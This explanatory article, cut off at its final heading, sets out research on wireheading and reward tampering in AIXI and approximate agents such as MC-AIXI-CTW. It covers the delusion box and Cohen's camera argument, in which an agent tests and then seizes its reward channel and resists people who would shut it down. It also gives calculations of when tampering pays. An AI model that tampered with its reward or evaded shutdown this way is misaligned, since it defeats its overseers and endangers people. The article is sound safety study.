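# Wireheading and reward tampering in approximate AIXI agents with learned world models

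## How AIXI works and what reward tampering means

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to collect as much reward as it can. AIXI assumes only that some computer program could generate everything the agent will perceive. No computer can run it, but researchers treat it as a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence and have proposed several agents that approximate it.

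The reward that such an agent maximises comes from a source such as a sensor, a piece of software or a person pressing a button. An agent that gains control of this source may get more reward than it would by doing its task. Researchers disagree about whether approximations of AIXI, which learn imperfectly and have limited planning, have an incentive to do this.

### The loop of action and percept

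At each step $t$, AIXI takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. For a cleaning robot, the actions might be motor commands and the observations camera images. A light-beam sensor across the intake counts the specks of dirt that pass, and a small program converts the count into a reward between 0 and 1. The sensor, the program and the wire between them form the reward channel, the physical route by which the reward reaches the agent.

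The history is the sequence of all past actions and percepts. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. AIXI uses the whole history, without the common assumption in reinforcement learning that the latest situation contains everything relevant to the next one.

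To compare policies, the agent needs to know how far ahead to count. That number of steps, $m$, is the horizon. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$, is then

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+m} \mid h \,\right]$$

or in words, the average total reward from now until $m$ steps ahead, if $\nu$ is the real environment and the agent follows $\pi$. (Some versions of AIXI count infinitely many steps and multiply later rewards by ever smaller weights.) Only rewards enter the sum. A camera image of a clean floor has no value to the robot except as a clue to future rewards.

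### The universal prior and the Bayesian mixture

If the robot knew its environment, finding the best policy would be a matter of calculation. AIXI starts without that knowledge, so it considers every computable environment at once and gives each a weight $w_\nu$. The weighted average is the Bayesian mixture, written with the Greek letter ξ (xi), which gives AIXI its name:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

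The left side is the probability that the mixture gives to the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. It is the sum of the probabilities that the candidate environments give to those percepts, each multiplied by the candidate's weight. Bayes' rule adjusts the weights as experience comes in. A candidate gains weight if it gave the actual percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and its weight permanently becomes zero if it gave them probability zero.

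The starting weights form the universal prior. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) gives each environment program a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 100-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit program. This quantifies Occam's razor while keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence.

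The mixture learns quickly. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) restates a bound of Hutter's: whatever actions the agent takes, the expected squared errors of the mixture's predictions, summed over all time, total at most $K \ln 2$, where $K$ is roughly the length of the shortest program for the true environment. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 693, so the errors must shrink toward zero. But the bound covers only predictions about actions the agent takes. It doesn't limit errors about actions the agent has never tried, which may include touching the light beam.

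An agent that predicts well can still act badly. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action leads to "heaven" (reward 1 forever) or "hell" (reward 0 forever). The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so an agent that cannot know beforehand which environment it is in must fail completely in one of them. AIXI is optimal only on average over all environments, weighted by the prior.

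### The decision rule

In the form that Veness and colleagues give it, AIXI's choice at step $t$ is

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \dots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \left[ r_t + \dots + r_{t+m} \right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_{t+m}) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \dots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols read as follows:

- $a_t^*$ is the action that AIXI takes, and $\arg\max_{a_t}$ means "the action $a_t$ that makes everything to the right as large as possible".
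- $\sum_{o_t r_t}$ adds up over every observation and reward that could come next.
- The dots repeat this pair of operations, a best action and then a sum over percepts, for each step up to $t+m$.
- $[r_t + \dots + r_{t+m}]$ is the total reward along one imagined future.
- $q$ is a program, $\ell(q)$ its length in bits, and $U$ a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
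- The condition under the last sum admits only those programs that, with all the past and imagined actions as input, print exactly the past and imagined percepts.
- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight that each admitted program contributes.

AIXI learns through the last sum, which includes only programs that reproduce the past. Everything to the left of that sum is planning. The planning part alternates maximums and sums, a method known as expectimax, which assumes that the agent will also choose well at every later step, using whatever it has learned by then. AIXI therefore needs no separate curiosity bonus. It explores when the information seems likely to add more reward later than the agent gives up by exploring.

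### Why no computer can run AIXI

To evaluate the last sum, a computer would have to find every program that reproduces the history. Some programs will run for a billion steps without printing the next percept, and no general method can tell whether they ever will. Planning also takes a lot of computation. Even with only four actions, ten possible percepts and ten steps to plan, a direct calculation has about $10^{16}$ branches.

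Hutter's 2003 paper described AIXI as "asymptotically computable", which suggests that a machine could get ever closer to AIXI's choices with more time. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that this is impossible in general. Two actions may have exactly equal value, and no finite computation can detect such a tie. With an infinite horizon, the original definition of value also counts only futures in which the interaction never ends, which makes value even harder to compute. However, a machine can approach the choices of a modified agent that defines value differently and accepts any action within a small margin of the best.

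Practical and semi-practical approximations simplify AIXI in different ways. Hutter's AIXI*tl* considers only programs of limited length and running time, and follows the one with the highest reward estimate that a formal proof supports. MC-AIXI-CTW, built by Veness and colleagues, learns with context trees and plans by random simulation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists others, including a "speed prior" that restricts the candidate environments so that a computer can handle them. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions and optimises only the next one. A learned universal predictor replaces the mixture with a neural network trained on the outputs of random programs. Reflective AIXI gives the agent and its candidate environments access to the same oracle, an idealised device whose answers a computer can approach in the limit.

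### Reward tampering, wireheading and the delusion box

Reward tampering means raising the reward signal by interfering with the process that produces or delivers it, without doing the intended task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the *observed* reward, the number that reaches the agent. Tampering weakens or breaks the link between the two. The cleaning robot could rewrite the program that scores the dirt count, which they call reward function tampering. It could also tamper with the reward function's input by hanging a thread in the light beam, so that the count rises as the thread flutters.

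Wireheading, the older name, alludes to experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains. The rats pressed a button to stimulate themselves and, according to Everitt and colleagues, even forgot to eat and sleep. Writers use the term loosely. Everitt and colleagues use it for an agent that alters its reward program or the program's output, while *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, applies it to direct control of the reward signal, the sensors or both.

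The delusion box is a thought experiment from Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They split the environment into an inner environment and a box that stands between it and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts: an ordinary action for the inner environment, and a small program $d_t$ for the box. If the inner environment emits the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

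$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. In this set-up the reward is part of the observation, so the agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum, and leave the rest of the observation as it was. The box is hypothetical and stands for any control that a capable agent might gain over its own inputs.

### Tampering and badly specified rewards

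Suppose the robot discovers that it can tip its bin onto the carpet and vacuum up the same dirt again. Its reward climbs while the room stays dirty. The reward channel still works, since the beam counts real dirt and the program scores the count as written. But the designers rewarded the robot for collecting dirt when they wanted a clean floor. This is a misspecified reward, and researchers call exploiting one specification gaming or reward hacking. With the thread in the beam, by contrast, the count no longer measures dirt.

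*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that fixing ordinary reward hacking requires a better specification of the task, whereas preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal. Even a perfect definition of a clean floor would therefore not solve the problem of the thread.

Authors nevertheless define these categories differently. The same 2025 paper counts wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from their definition of tampering, but describe tampering with inputs as a kind of gaming. Ring and Orseau introduce the delusion box with the example of a robot that turns in circles to earn a reward meant for exploration, which most of the other authors would call only a misspecified reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in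 a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), which studies a simulated cleaning task, uses "specification gaming" for any exploitation of the literal reward that departs from the designer's intent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the field into flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy.

Better definitions will not remove all of this fuzziness, because the distinction depends on what the designers meant. Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard mathematical description of the environment is not enough to identify tampering with a reward function. Someone must also specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which conditions the designers took for granted. AIXI's formula does not include this information. It represents both tipping out the bin and hanging up the thread as sequences of actions with predicted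 rewards.

### How an agent outside its environment can tamper

AIXI's separation from its environment does not rule out reward tampering. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, meaning that it acts on the environment from outside and nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but is not in the game. The score counter is in the game, however, so a player who finds a glitch that fills the counter can use it without any change to himself.

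AIXI's reward is in the same position. Genewein and colleagues define the environment as the dynamics of the world together with the reward function, and Hutter's original account places the humans who hand out rewards there too. The agent receives a finished number at the border, but the causes of that number all lie on the far side, where actions can reach them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts this into one line:

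$$r = d_s(u(s))$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $u(s)$ is the reward the designers intend for that state, and $d_s$ is a function that turns the intended reward into the one the agent receives. The subscript indicates that $d_s$ is part of the state, so an action that changes the state can also change $d_s$, for instance into a function that always returns 1.

Some invented numbers show how the decision rule handles such an option. Suppose cleaning earns the robot 0.6 per step, while hanging up the thread takes three steps without reward and then yields 1 per step. If the robot is certain the thread will work and adds up reward over five steps, it chooses cleaning, which earns 3 against 2 for tampering. Over ten steps it chooses tampering, which earns 7 against 6. Now suppose the mixture gives the thread only a 50% chance of working, and that if it fails, the robot can see this after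 one more step of zero reward and go back to cleaning. Over ten steps the attempt is worth 5.3 on average, less than the 6 from cleaning. Over a hundred steps it is worth 77.3 against 60, so the robot attempts it.

Hutter warned in 2003 that intelligent agents may manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, and that where no such people exist AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". He nonetheless expected AIXI to resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking was unlikely to help its long-term survival. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) reaches the opposite conclusion about an AIXI whose programmers press a reward button when they like what it does. Such an agent would get more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what the programmers want. AIXI's formula is consistent with either conclusion. Hutter's expectation holds if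 tampering loses the agent more reward within its horizon than it gains, as it might for a robot that stopped recharging its battery, but not if the agent can tamper and still keep the battery charged.

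## The case that approximate AIXI agents will seek control of their reward

Agents that approximate AIXI predict less accurately and plan less far ahead than AIXI does, but most still take the action with the highest predicted reward. They may therefore have what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that tampering helps them get something else.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) write in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that designers who use reinforcement learning have to ensure that doing the task earns more reward than anything else the agent could do. This is easy with a weak agent, which has no better option, but the condition fails once an agent can take control of its reward. The algorithm is still working properly when this happens, because in their view hijacking the reward is "just the correct way for a reward maximizer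 to behave".

The same researchers apply this to AIXI in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). AIXI's candidate environments include one in which reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That environment is the true one, so it will probably come to dominate the mixture. If some plan would then let AIXI seize the computer and keep the reward at its maximum, AIXI would find and follow it. Cohen and colleagues construct an exception, an agent in a sealed room that counts only the rewards it receives before the door opens.

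This argument assumes unlimited hypotheses and perfect planning. The calculations of one agent that can run on a real computer help show whether the argument extends to such agents.

### How MC-AIXI-CTW chooses an action

MC-AIXI-CTW represents its actions, observations and rewards as bits. Veness and colleagues tested it on nine small problems, including the Cheese Maze, in which a simulated mouse looks for cheese. The mouse's four possible moves take 2 bits, and its observation takes 4, each showing whether one neighbouring cell is a wall. The reward takes 5 bits and is 10 for finding the cheese, −10 for bumping into a wall and −1 for any other move. These 5 bits encode a whole number from 0 to 31, so the experimenters added a constant to every reward to avoid negative numbers. Adding 10, for example, makes the cheese worth 20, an ordinary move 9 and bumping into a wall 0.

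At each step, the agent predicts, simulates, acts and learns.

**Predicting the bits.** The agent keeps one context tree for each bit of the percept. In the maze it has nine trees, four for the observation and five for the reward. A context tree sorts past experience by the bits that came just before. Starting from the most recent bit and reading backward, each bit selects a left or right branch, and every node on the path counts how often a 0 and how often a 1 came next. A node that has counted $a$ zeros and $b$ ones gives the next bit a probability of being 1 equal to

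$$\frac{b + \tfrac{1}{2}}{a + b + 1}$$

The estimated probability that the next bit is a one is 0.5 with no data and 0.875 after three ones and no zeros. Long contexts are more specific than short ones but have less data. The algorithm therefore averages the predictions of all possible trees up to a maximum depth, giving less weight to those with more complicated shapes. The result is a Bayesian mixture like AIXI's, but over a far smaller class of environments. In the maze, the maximum depth is about 96 bits, which covers eight to nine steps of history. The contexts include the agent's own actions, so the trees can predict different percepts for different moves.

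**Simulating futures.** Starting from the real history, the planner picks an action, draws a percept bit by bit from the trees' predictions, adds both to an imagined history and continues until it reaches the horizon, which is eight steps in the maze. While the imagined history $h$ is one that it has simulated before, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

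Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward in earlier simulations that took this action, $m$ is the number of steps left, and $\beta - \alpha$ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible reward. $T$ is the number of times the planner has visited a history, and $C$ is a constant. The left-hand term favours actions that have earned high rewards in simulation, and the right-hand term favours actions that the planner has rarely tried. The planner picks actions at random once a simulation goes beyond the histories it has already visited. At the end of each simulation, it adds up the rewards and updates the averages along the path.

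To choose an action, the agent runs a set number of simulations (500 per decision during learning) and takes the action with the highest average total reward. During learning, it sometimes acts at random instead. In the maze, the probability of a random action starts near 100% and falls to about 37% after 10,000 steps.

**Learning.** The environment returns a real percept, and the agent adds its bits to the counts in the trees.

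None of these steps refers to the designers' intentions, which affect the agent only through the reward bits it receives. The trees handle reward bits just as they handle observation bits. Only the planner reads the reward bits as a number and adds them up.

Suppose the maze also had a lever that set all five reward bits to 1, giving a reward of 31, compared with 20 for the cheese. Ignoring the averaging across contexts, one pull would raise the predicted probability of each reward bit being 1 on the next pull to 0.75. The expected reward would then be about 23, already more than the cheese, and after three pulls it would be about 27. A designer would call the lever a fault, but the agent represents it only as counts that lead to a larger sum of rewards, as long as the pattern fits within the bits that the trees cover.

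Performance guarantees for this kind of agent also suggest that it will tamper with its reward. Veness and colleagues consider environments with fixed rules in which the next percept depends only on the last few steps and no mistake is permanent. They prove that the average reward of a planner with a suitable Bayesian mixture approaches the best possible as its lifespan grows, and they argue less rigorously that the same should hold for MC-AIXI-CTW. The reward in this result is whatever the agent receives, so if pulling the lever yields the most reward, the result predicts that the agent will learn to pull it. The guarantee doesn't cover an irreversible seizure of the reward channel, because it assumes that the agent can always return to earlier situations.

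None of the nine test problems includes an action that interferes with the reward, although later gridworld demonstrations such as *AIXIjs* do. The tests do show that the agent can accept a lower reward now for a larger one later. In Extended Tiger, a pot of gold lies behind one of two doors and a tiger behind the other. The agent has to listen for the tiger while sitting, then stand up, then open a door. Listening reduces its reward. With tree search, the agent averaged a reward of 3.97 per step. A simpler planner, which compared only the possible next actions and assumed random behaviour afterwards, averaged -0.97. An agent would need the same ability to accept a lower reward at first if its tampering plan included several unrewarded steps.

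### Ring and Orseau's argument

The lever example assumes that the agent has already pulled the lever. Ring and Orseau ask how confident a reward maximiser has to be before it uses a delusion box, their device for rewriting percepts. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step it expects without using the box. The maximum reward per step is 1.

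If the agent uses the box, it can expect at least $P$. It receives 1 per step if the box exists, and the argument counts nothing for the case in which it doesn't. If the agent leaves the box alone, it can expect at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$. This figure generously assumes that an agent in a world without a box would earn the maximum at every step. The box is therefore the better choice whenever

$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \quad \text{or} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

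An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 per step from honest behaviour will use the box once it is 67% sure that the box exists, and an agent that expects 0.9 will use it once it is 91% sure. Both estimates are biased upward, so the agent may start using the box at a much lower probability.

Ring and Orseau present this as a "statement" with an "argument" rather than as a theorem with a proof. The agent does not know at the start that part of each action programs a box, but they assume it has explored enough to make $P$ as high as necessary. The agent also gives up nothing by using the box, because it can program it and act on the rest of the environment in the same step. The agent they analyse is not computable. They justify this by saying that only an incomputable agent can be sure to find the best strategy, which makes it useful for studying the limits of computable agents.

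The comparison does not require unlimited computation. An approximate agent may estimate $P$ and $\bar r$ badly, but if it chooses the larger expected reward, the same inequality applies to its estimates. The argument is weakest on exploration, because an agent that never considers the box likely will not use it.

Hutter expected concern for survival to keep AIXI from hacking its reward. Ring and Orseau reach a different result for a mortal agent, whose code is stored in the environment, which can read and overwrite it. In the case they analyse, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that makes the box output zero. The agent therefore receives the maximum reward for exactly as long as its original code survives, so an optimal reward maximiser that fully knows its environment behaves just like an agent whose only goal is survival. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

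A reward-seeking agent can tamper and still protect itself, because it can falsify only its reward and keep watching for threats. But an agent whose goal is defined over its observations would have to replace those observations, and could then no longer see the world. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the delusion box.

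### Two explanations of the same rewards

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a reason why an agent would investigate its reward channel. Their summary for general readers, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* in The Conversation, describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The box is always right, so the designers have no trouble specifying what they want.

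After a while, the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

- **The box explanation:** the reward is the number that the box displays.
- **The camera explanation:** the reward is the number that the camera sees.

Both explanations fit all the data, because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. As long as they make the same predictions, Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights as the prior set them. The argument that the true hypothesis will come to dominate AIXI's mixture leaves this out. Observing more rewards won't make the true hypothesis dominate if a false one predicts them equally well. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Cohen says that earlier arguments about AI risk missed this point. He calls the box explanation "distal" (far from the agent) and the camera explanation "proximal" (near it).

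If the box explanation is correct, the agent can get more reward only by improving the world, but if the camera explanation is correct, it may be able to get the maximum by controlling what the camera sees. An agent with many steps ahead of it therefore gains by finding out which is right. To test this, it could hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would then match the paper, and this single observation would rule out the box explanation. From then on, the agent would try to maximise the number that the camera sees.

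The agent tampers here because it has learned something true about its reward, so a more accurate world model would make tampering more likely. One of the podcast's hosts suggests that the designers could try to prevent this with training examples in which they cover the camera and tell the agent that the resulting rewards do not count. Cohen replies that they would have to send this message through a physical signal, such as a button. The camera explanation could then fit the data again if it became "the reward is the number that the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the button". This version would be slightly more complicated, and Cohen thinks it is worth studying whether designers could make the explanation so complicated that the agent never considers it.

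The Conversation article also argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would keep trying to reduce the risk of anything, including asteroids and people, ever damaging or blocking its camera. It could always use more energy for this purpose, so it would end up competing with humanity for all the energy on Earth.

### When an uncertain attempt pays

As with the thread in the cleaning robot's light beam, whether an uncertain attempt pays depends on the horizon. A simpler example gives the exact probability of success that the agent needs. Suppose that honest work pays 0.5 per step. Tampering takes five unpaid steps and then pays 1 per step if it works. If it fails, the agent finds out immediately after those five steps and returns to work. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to success, and let $m$ be the number of steps it counts. Honest work earns $0.5m$ in total, while the attempt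 earns on average

$$(m - 5)\,[\,p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot 0.5\,]$$

The attempt has the higher expected reward when

$$p > \frac{5}{m - 5}$$

| Horizon (steps) | Honest work | Attempt, if it works | Attempt, if it fails | Probability of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | Never pays |
| 12 | 6 | 7 | 3.5 | More than 71% |
| 20 | 10 | 15 | 7.5 | More than 33% |
| 100 | 50 | 95 | 47.5 | More than 5.3% |
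| 1,000 | 500 | 995 | 497.5 | More than 0.5% |

A failed attempt reduces the agent's total reward by 2.5 at every horizon, because the agent loses five steps of honest reward. The gain from success grows with each additional step, so any positive probability of success makes an attempt worthwhile if the horizon is long enough and the agent doesn't discount later rewards. The required probability can be far below the 67% that Ring and Orseau's formula gives for the same honest reward. Their formula allows for the worst case, in which a mistaken attempt earns nothing, whereas this agent can resume earning honest reward after a failure.

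The thresholds also depend on how much reward honest work earns. At 0.9 per step, tampering adds less reward, and an agent with a 100-step horizon must assign it a more than 47% chance of success before trying it. The threshold is lower when the agent can test early whether tampering will work. If honest work earns 0.5 per step and the first unrewarded step settles the question, a failed attempt loses only one step of reward, and the threshold over 100 steps falls from 5.3% to about 1.1%.

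For an agent with AIXI's prior, the lengths of the two explanations determine $p$. Suppose that tampering works only if the camera explanation is correct, and that its program is four bits longer than the program for the box explanation. The prior odds against the camera explanation are then 16 to 1, so its probability is about 5.9%. This is just enough to justify the attempt over 100 steps. With ten extra bits, the probability is about 0.1%, and the attempt is worthwhile only if the horizon is longer than about 5,130 steps. With a hundred extra bits, the horizon would have to exceed $10^{30}$ steps.

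MC-AIXI-CTW plans over much shorter periods. During learning, Veness and colleagues used horizons of between two and twelve steps. In eight of the nine problems the horizon was ten steps or fewer, too short for this attempt to earn more reward than working. But random exploration could still lead the agent to tamper by accident. An agent that chooses at random among four actions will begin any particular five-action sequence about once in 1,024 steps. After the five steps without reward, tampering earns a reward of 1 per step, compared with 0.5 for working, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead will prefer to continue.

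### What the argument from two explanations assumes

In his Hear This Idea interview, Cohen goes through six assumptions behind the 2022 argument. An approximation of AIXI could violate any of them.

1. **The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.** Cohen gives the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what earns points. An approximation with a simple world model may not be able to represent the relevant hypotheses. MC-AIXI-CTW's trees record which bits tend to follow which recent bits, and have no direct way to represent a camera.

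2. **The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of information.** Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce such agents unless someone deliberately designs a different kind. MC-AIXI-CTW meets the assumption in part. Its simulations update the trees as if the imagined percepts were real, so the planner takes account of what the agent would learn, but only if the benefit arrives within the horizon. A pessimistic agent like the one that Cohen and Hutter (2020) define in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* might never run the test, because its design discourages novel actions.

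3. **The agent does not start with an overwhelming bias toward the box explanation.** A chess program probably does have the equivalent bias. "I get reward for winning at chess" is much simpler than a hypothesis that includes the Earth, a computer on it and a way to interfere with that computer. An agent whose work already requires it to model computers and cameras needs little extra complexity to represent the camera explanation.

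4. **Testing the explanations costs little.** This can fail for a short-sighted agent, since even a brief experiment takes up much of the time that it counts.

5. **The agent's actions are varied enough to give it control of its reward.** A program that can only move chess pieces would struggle to affect anything beyond the board. A robot or a program with internet access has many more options.

6. **The agent can defeat people who try to stop it.** Cohen thinks this very likely for a sufficiently advanced agent, but present approximations of AIXI are nowhere near that level.

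The last two assumptions matter even for small acts of tampering. Cohen argues that people would shut down an agent that visibly interfered with its reward, so tampering would be a poor way to collect long-term reward. He therefore doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to take over the world. However, the threat of shutdown only deters an agent whose world model predicts it. A limited agent that has never experienced a shutdown may assign shutdown almost no probability, and tamper when a more capable agent would wait.

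## The case that limited learners may not pursue the reward signal

Two separate arguments suggest that an approximation of AIXI might not tamper with its reward channel. The first is that a limited agent may never discover that tampering would increase its reward. The second is that training an agent with reward may not produce an agent that pursues reward. If an agent does pursue reward and only lacks the ability to discover this, a faster computer or a better world model may be enough to make it tamper.

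### Shortcuts that a limited agent cannot find

MC-AIXI-CTW predicts each bit of a percept from the bits just before it, up to a maximum depth. Suppose each step takes 10 bits (2 for the action, 4 for the observation and 4 for the reward) and the context trees have a maximum depth of 40 bits. Suppose also that a switch on the wall raises the reward to its maximum after a delay.

If the agent flips the switch in step 1, the trees can use that action to predict the reward in steps 1 to 4. By step 5 the action is more than 40 bits back. If the high reward arrives in step 6 and nothing else in the agent's percepts has changed, the trees have the same context whether or not the agent flipped the switch. They can learn that high rewards tend to follow high rewards, but not what starts them. Extra simulations would not help, because every simulation draws its percepts from the same trees.

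The settings that Veness and colleagues chose give some idea of how short this memory can be:

| Problem | Bits per step | Maximum depth (bits) | Steps of memory | Planning horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Grid | 4 | 96 | 24 | 12 |
| Cheese Maze | 11 | 96 | 8.7 | 8 |
| Pacman | 26 | 96 | 3.7 | 4 |
| TicTacToe | 25 | 64 | 2.6 | 9 |

In TicTacToe the agent planned nine steps ahead and came close to optimal play with less than three steps of memory, because each observation showed the whole board, including the results of moves it no longer remembered. A light that came on with the switch and stayed on would help a tampering agent in the same way. The trees could learn that flipping the switch turns on the light, that the light stays on, and that high rewards come while it is on. A short memory therefore keeps the agent from linking tampering to reward only when the reward is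 delayed and the tampering leaves no visible trace in the meantime.

Even with the light, the planner has to look far enough ahead to reach the reward in step 6. The four-step horizon in the Pacman problem would be too short.

The planner may also run too few simulations to discover tampering. Suppose tampering takes five particular actions in a row, each chosen from four options, and earns nothing until the end. If the planner picked every simulated action at random, 500 simulations would have a 39% chance of including that sequence. For a sequence of eight actions, the chance would be below 1%. It would rise to 32% with 25,000 simulations, the number Veness and colleagues used to get near-optimal results in the Tiger and Extended Tiger problems. The real planner may do worse, since it favours actions that have already earned reward in simulation.

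### What more computation changes

One could reply that these limits are only settings. Veness and colleagues report that raising the depth or horizon makes the agent more capable and increases computing time only in proportion. The time per step doesn't grow as the agent gains experience, so it can run for millions of steps. In the Pacman problem, its results improved with more experience and with more simulations.

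*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), an earlier paper on the same kind of agent, notes that the search's estimates converge to the true values given enough time. Later designs need less time. The agent in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) needs far fewer simulations per step because it reduces its history to a small set of states, which lets it keep its search tree and value estimates for its whole lifetime.

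But more search only helps an agent make better use of the world model it has. If the model is missing the link between the switch and the reward, the search will converge on the wrong answer. Longer plans also rely more on the model. Veness and colleagues prove a bound on the total squared error of the agent's value estimates, and this bound grows with the cube of the horizon.

Deeper context trees solve this only in part. A context tree cannot skip bits, so to use a bit 50 places back, it must first sort its experience by the 49 more recent bits. It therefore has to learn the effect of the switch separately for each sequence of events that might come in between. Increasing the depth from 40 to 100 bits would make it possible to use that bit, but the agent might still need an enormous amount of experience. A model that could represent "the switch is on" as a single fact would need much less.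 State abstraction could provide such a model if it keeps the right fact.

Limited ability is therefore a weak safeguard. Designers also have a good reason to remove the limits, because a short memory and a short horizon keep an agent from finding plans that earn delayed rewards as intended, as well as plans to tamper with the reward.

### Turner's argument about motive

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay that reward is not the optimization target of the agents that reinforcement learning produces. He was writing about model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free agent has no built-in world model to plan with. Its policy is typically a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, which training changes after the agent has acted. In the simplest version, the change is

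$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ after history $h$, $R$ is the total reward that followed, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The $\nabla_\theta$ term is the direction to change the parameters to make that action more likely, so a high reward produces a large change in favour of the action. The reward appears in the training rule, but the network can choose its next action without predicting or calculating any reward.

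Turner concludes that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward an agent each time it puts trash in a can. The agent's network is probably representing trash and cans at those moments, so training strengthens its tendency to find trash and put it away. The agent may later learn that the button produces the reward, but training hasn't reinforced decisions based on that fact. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers the reward to the completed task when it can't have both.

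Exploration also matters, because a policy gradient method learns only from actions the agent has tried. If a new agent has a one-in-a-million chance per step of pulling a lever that gives the maximum reward, it has only about a 10% chance of pulling it in 100,000 steps. Until it does, the lever's reward can't strengthen its tendency to pull the lever. Turner points out that theorems guaranteeing that an algorithm will find the highest-reward policy rely on conditions that fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

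*2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2025) defends the argument against evidence that language models cheat on their tasks. Turner says the cheating is almost entirely specification gaming, such as hard-coding the answers to a test, and doesn't show that the models value the reward number itself. However, he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that an agent would not know about reward early in training, when its main motives form. Language models learn the concept from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen existing reward-seeking thoughts. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer unless someone deliberately aims for one.

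Commenters on Turner's 2025 post disagreed. One thought it plausible that AI systems would care about the literal reward, much as some people become addicted to drugs. Another doubted that the distinction mattered, except in rare cases where a system can overwrite the reward directly. A third mentioned a system that was told to make a function run faster and instead made the timer return zero. A reply classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, that would make the change reward tampering, whatever the system's motive.

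Turner's argument about motive is therefore compatible with some tampering. A policy that happened to pull a lever that raised its reward during training may keep pulling it because training reinforced that action. The argument does make it less likely that the policy will search for new ways to raise the reward.

de Font Reaulx, in a 2026 talk, separates the same two roles of reward, as a signal that updates the agent and as the thing it tries to achieve. On his view, reward signals are evidence about a quantity of basic value, and the agent pursues that quantity. An agent of this kind could have reason to discount a reward that it had forged.

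### Agents that rank plans by predicted reward

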